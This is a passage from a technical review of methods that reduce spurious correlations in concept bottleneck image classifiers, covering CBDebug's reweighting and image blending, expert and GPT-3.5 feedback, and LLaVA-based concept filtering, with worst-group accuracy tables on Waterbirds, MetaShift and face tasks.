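| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the unweighted data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water. Perfect weights would make the share 26% for both. With CBDebug's weights, the shares are about 61% and 12%, so the correlation is much weaker but remains. The correction also depends heavily on the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. Without any such photographs, no weights could remove the correlation.

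To rely less on these few images, CBDebug also alters some of the typical ones. The lower an image's weight, the more likely the method is to change it:

$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max} - u_i}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma = 2$ in most tests. For a CBM with text concepts, the altered image is a blend of 75% of the original and 25% of a picture of a marked concept. A waterbird on water might be blended with bamboo, for instance, and keep the label "waterbird". Finally, the method retrains the model on the altered and weighted images.

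### How well the retraining works

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on the post hoc CBM and on PIP-Net, whose concepts are unnamed, recurring image patches. Neither model learns from human concept labels. In the MetaShift task, the models tell cats from dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. In the face task, they judge hair color, and the misleading cue is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

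| Model and task | Before | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| Post hoc CBM, faces | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed the post hoc CBM every time. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that PIP-Net copes better because it uses 100 to 200 concepts, while the post hoc CBM uses only 10 to 30, so PIP-Net has more left after a deletion. CBDebug did best in all five comparisons, though it lowered average accuracy over all face images from 76.2% to 68.7%. In another test, on skin images with misleading rulers, ink and hair, it raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.58, which is only slightly better than guessing.

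Most of the post hoc CBM's improvement comes from the weights. On Waterbirds and faces, weighting without blending gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than the full method. For PIP-Net on Waterbirds, the altered images mattered more, adding about five points.

Methods that need neither concepts nor an expert can come fairly close to CBDebug. Just Train Twice trains a model once, then again with more weight on the images it misclassified. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to images on which the biased network does poorly. Just Train Twice did not improve PIP-Net, but with Learning from Failure, PIP-Net reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug scored 1.3 points higher on MetaShift, which is less than its own variation between sessions. PIP-Net is built on ConvNeXt-tiny, which on its own reached 81.6%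 on Waterbirds without any debugging in the masking study discussed earlier. The two studies trained their models differently, but CBDebug may mainly recover accuracy that the concept model had lost.

### What it asks of the expert

The expert has little to review. Six computer science graduate students each reviewed four models. For the post hoc CBM, they read a list of at most a few dozen words, and for PIP-Net, they looked at ten example patches per concept. They agreed on 97.9% of PIP-Net's Waterbirds concepts, but their agreement on the post hoc CBM's concepts was only 51.4% for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift. Seeing that a patch shows bamboo seems easier than deciding whether the word "porous" could describe a bird.

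These disagreements may affect the result. For the post hoc CBM on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. When GPT-3.5 marked the concepts instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 58.3%, at least as high as with the students, with a standard deviation of 6 points over three training runs. A language model can apparently replace the expert for simple tasks like this one.

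Enouen and Galhotra warn that wrong feedback can undo the gains. If someone marks "webbed feet" as spurious, for example, CBDebug gives more weight to photographs in which the detected feet don't match the label, which teaches the model to ignore its best evidence. If they instead overlook a spurious concept, the retrained model can rely on that shortcut more heavily.

With CBDebug, an expert also can't mark a concept as spurious for only one class. In a task that includes both beds and cats, the concept "cat" is misleading for identifying beds but essential for identifying cats. Deleting only the weight that connects "cat" to the bed class can handle this case.

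### Cleaning the concepts before training

It may be better to keep spurious concepts out from the start. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (Kim, Wang and Qiu, 2024) automates this with GPT-3 and LLaVA, a language model that accepts images.

GPT-3 first proposes concepts for each class. LLaVA then describes every training image in a sentence, and GPT-3 reduces the sentences to keywords. The method flags any keyword that correlates strongly with the label as possibly spurious, and drops proposed concepts that resemble a flagged keyword. In a task with can openers and letter openers, it flagged "can" because can openers usually appear next to cans. For cats and dogs, the flagged keywords included "couch", "bench" and "leash".

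This filter can discard useful concepts, because they also correlate with the label. It probably works because one-sentence descriptions mention objects and scenery more often than details such as the shape of a beak. It can also miss spurious concepts. The can openers that the final model classified correctly all had the concept "a counter", which describes the kitchen rather than the tool.

LLaVA next labels each image with the remaining concepts it shows, and a CBM learns from these labels, even though they are poor. On the 112 bird attributes, LLaVA found 92% of those that the human labels marked as present, but only 21% of its positive labels were right. Some mistakes come from the background, such as labeling a can opener on a wooden table as made of wood. Kim and colleagues therefore used other image models to cut out the main object before LLaVA labeled the images again. For can openers,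 this reduced the share labeled "wood material" from 21% to 3%. Cleaning the labels for just this concept and "knife-like shape" raised the CBM's worst-group accuracy on can openers from 80% to 90%.

| Model | Waterbirds | Cats and dogs | Openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 72.6% | 62.1% | 68.0% |
| Post hoc CBM | 31.6% | 71.4% | 45.0% |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 83.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
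| CBM with human concept labels | 85.0% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

These figures are worst-group accuracies. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, requires a group label for every training image and focuses training on the group with the highest loss.

The Waterbirds column contains a rare direct test of concept supervision under a shift. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, the CBM with human labels is 12.4 points more accurate on the worst group than the standard model. This fits Koh and colleagues' argument about shared concepts. However, Kim and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which required group labels for those images.

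### What has to be true for a repair to work

All these repairs require someone to recognize the spurious concept. With PIP-Net, a person can do this by looking at the patches, even if the concept has no name. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that many automatically assigned names did not match what activated the concepts, so deleting a unit called "water" may remove something else. The pruning method of Zhang and colleagues needs no names, but it removes concepts that are unstable under image corruption, and these may not be the spurious ones.

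There may also be no spurious concept to remove, because the scores of other concepts can carry the spurious information. Kim and colleagues gave a post hoc CBM only the 112 bird attributes, none of which describes the background, then trained a classifier to predict the background from the CBM's concept scores. The classifier was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 53.0% for a CBM trained on human concept labels and 90.1% for the standard model's features. The post hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy was only 31.6%.

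The repairs also assume that the model can detect the core concepts. Reweighting the data or restricting the label predictor to causal links, as De Felice and colleagues do, can make it rely more on webbed feet, but this helps little if the concept predictor can't detect them. For the post hoc CBM, CBDebug retrains only the label predictor, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed below 60% on average. Kim and colleagues' CBM, whose concept predictor learned the bird attributes from human labels, reached 85.0% with a smaller image network and no later repair.
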